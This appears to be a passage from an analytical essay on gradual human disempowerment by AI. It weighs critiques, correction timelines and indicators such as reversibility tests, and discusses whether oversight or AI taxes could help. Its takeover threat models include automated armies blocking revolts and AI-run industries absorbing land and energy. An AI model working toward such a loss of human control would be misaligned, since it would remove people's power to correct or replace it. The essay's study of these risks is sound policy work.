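*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) can be read as an argument that k is smaller than these scenarios suggest. Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who lose jobs or freedoms tend to organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist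 Party can restrict AI for its own reasons, so a single worldwide decline in human control is unlikely.

The criticism is largely right but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might fail, as it often does. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that unrest could end up strengthening those in power. He also thinks events might follow a gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt.

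His argument implies that a gradual loss of control will produce strikes, riots and perhaps wars if people resist. These would be incidents that governments could learn from. The process might also be more violent than the smooth decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Is there time to correct a slow harm?

A slow harm seems less dangerous than a sudden one because people have time to respond. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines structural risk to include unintended harm whose causes extend over so long that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". The paper gives gradual loss of control as an example, but leaves such risks out of its safety plan because the solutions are mostly political.

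The response to ozone depletion supports their optimism. Chin recounts that scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators might be damaging the ozone layer, and that governments signed a treaty to phase them out in 1987. Those 13 years were enough time to act. But scientists could measure the ozone layer, manufacturers could develop substitutes, and no government's hold on power depended on the chemicals.

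A definition can't show that there will be enough time. Correction works only if

time to notice + time to agree + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose people need ten years to notice that they are losing influence, five to agree on a remedy and five to carry it out. Those 20 years are enough if the loss of control takes 40 years, but not if it takes 15. The EU needed more than five years to get from its first proposal for an AI law to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research so much that people have "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". If so, people could lose control gradually, without any sudden jump, and still too fast for legislatures to respond.

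It is also unclear who would make the corrections. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has no central authority and no agreed goals, so people can lose control through many local decisions that are each reasonable. Societies have survived past mistakes partly because their institutions failed at different times and for different reasons. That protection weakens if ministries, banks and newspapers everywhere rely on the same few AI models.

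### From less influence to permanent loss

A large loss of influence would not necessarily be a catastrophe. People already delegate important decisions to central banks and courts, and can change the law if they dislike the results. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, disempowerment is existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Each step towards that outcome needs its own argument, because evidence for the early steps does not establish the last one.

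Kulveit and colleagues offer reasons why the loss of control might be permanent. Automated police and armies could prevent the revolts that have removed bad governments in the past. A company or country that took decisions back from AI could fall behind competitors that did not. In their account, this could lead to extinction if AI-run industries take the land, energy and supply chains that people need to survive.

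The argument about armies is the stronger of the two, because past rulers depended on people who could disobey. The argument about competition is weaker if countries act together, although they have found that difficult. Extinction would also require that no group of people anywhere keeps enough land and power to support itself. Direct evidence for any of these final steps would come too late to use, so confidence in them should be lower than in the claim that companies will automate work.

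### What would count as evidence?

The theory can seem to fit any observation. People becoming poorer could be a sign of absolute disempowerment, but their becoming richer could also be a sign of relative disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues expect growth and apparent prosperity to hide the loss of control. A decade without an incident would not refute the theory either, since it predicts none.

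Researchers have to examine each link in the argument separately to make it testable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of income, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, the complexity of laws, and how effectively democratic procedures still influence outcomes. The table builds on these suggestions, but Kulveit and colleagues did not propose its specific tests.

| Link in the argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
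|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human labour | Labour's share of income falls steeply where companies use AI most | AI does much of the work, but labour's share stays about the same |
| States need citizens less | Governments respond less to voters as more of their revenue comes from AI | Governments with and without such revenue respond equally well |
| Losses spread | AI companies win weaker rules as they grow | Legislatures tighten the rules even as the companies grow |
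| The loss is hard to reverse | Agencies try to take a task back from AI and cannot | Agencies regularly take tasks back when voters or courts demand it |

Each measure has weaknesses. Several estimates of labour's share of US income have drifted down since about 2000, before modern AI, so a further fall of a few points would prove little. Laws can also become more complex because society does. Comparing countries or industries that adopt AI at different speeds would be more informative than tracking a single national trend.

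The reversibility test is the most useful because people can run it on purpose. A tax office could process a sample of cases without AI every year and record the time taken and the number of errors. If the staff could still do the work, the process would be reversible, at least in that office, but if they could no longer do it at all, the office would be warned years before anyone needed to take the work back.

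People who expect a gradual loss of control should also say in advance what would change their minds. If AI did half of all paid work in some country for ten years, and voters there could still replace the government, tax AI companies and overrule automated decisions, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

### Whether it is likely, and whether oversight would stop it

People often treat gradual disempowerment as an argument for regulation. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the process is and how likely better oversight is to prevent it. The benefit of oversight is the product of these two probabilities. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own for the process, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal guess in 2024 was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

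Someone who thinks a gradual loss of control is 30% likely, but gives oversight only a 5% chance of stopping it, should expect oversight to lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks it is only 5% likely, but gives oversight a 50% chance of stopping it, should expect a reduction of 2.5 points, and so has more reason to support a regulator despite being much less worried.

Ordinary oversight may well not be enough. Chin notes that the hazard is difficult to address at its source because it is capable AI, which people want. Rules that require incident reports would not reveal a loss of control that happened without incidents. Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries would benefit from getting around them. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

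Governments are also at risk. A body with the mandate, information and power to prevent a harm must also want to act. The Federal Reserve and the FAA failed to use their powers in time, although neither depended on the dangerous activity for its income. A government that depended on AI companies for most of its revenue would have a direct interest in letting them grow. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a further danger, in which institutions come to regard human deliberation as an expensive delay and remove it. This is speculation about the world around 2049, but an agency under pressure to cut costs could plausibly begin to do this.

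*Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues also list such taxes among the possible remedies. But the tax could itself turn a country into a rentier state. To avoid this, economists who study oil-rich countries have suggested paying the revenue directly to citizens and then taxing part of it back, so that the government still has to ask its people for money.

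Kasirzadeh's proposal is less vulnerable to a single government changing its mind. She recommends many bodies that each watch one sector and share data about how harms combine, along with central control of the most advanced AI to address decisive risks. Such a network could still weaken, as the US council of financial regulators did in the 2010s, especially if no dramatic event reminded politicians why it existed.

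These doubts weaken the case for relying on a regulator alone and strengthen the case for acting early. Norway had its institutions in place before its oil money arrived, and they survived it. A legislature that still depends on voters' taxes can require agencies to keep people able to do essential work and to publish the measurements that would reveal a decline, and it can decide who receives the revenue from AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a later legislature may have less reason to do any of this.
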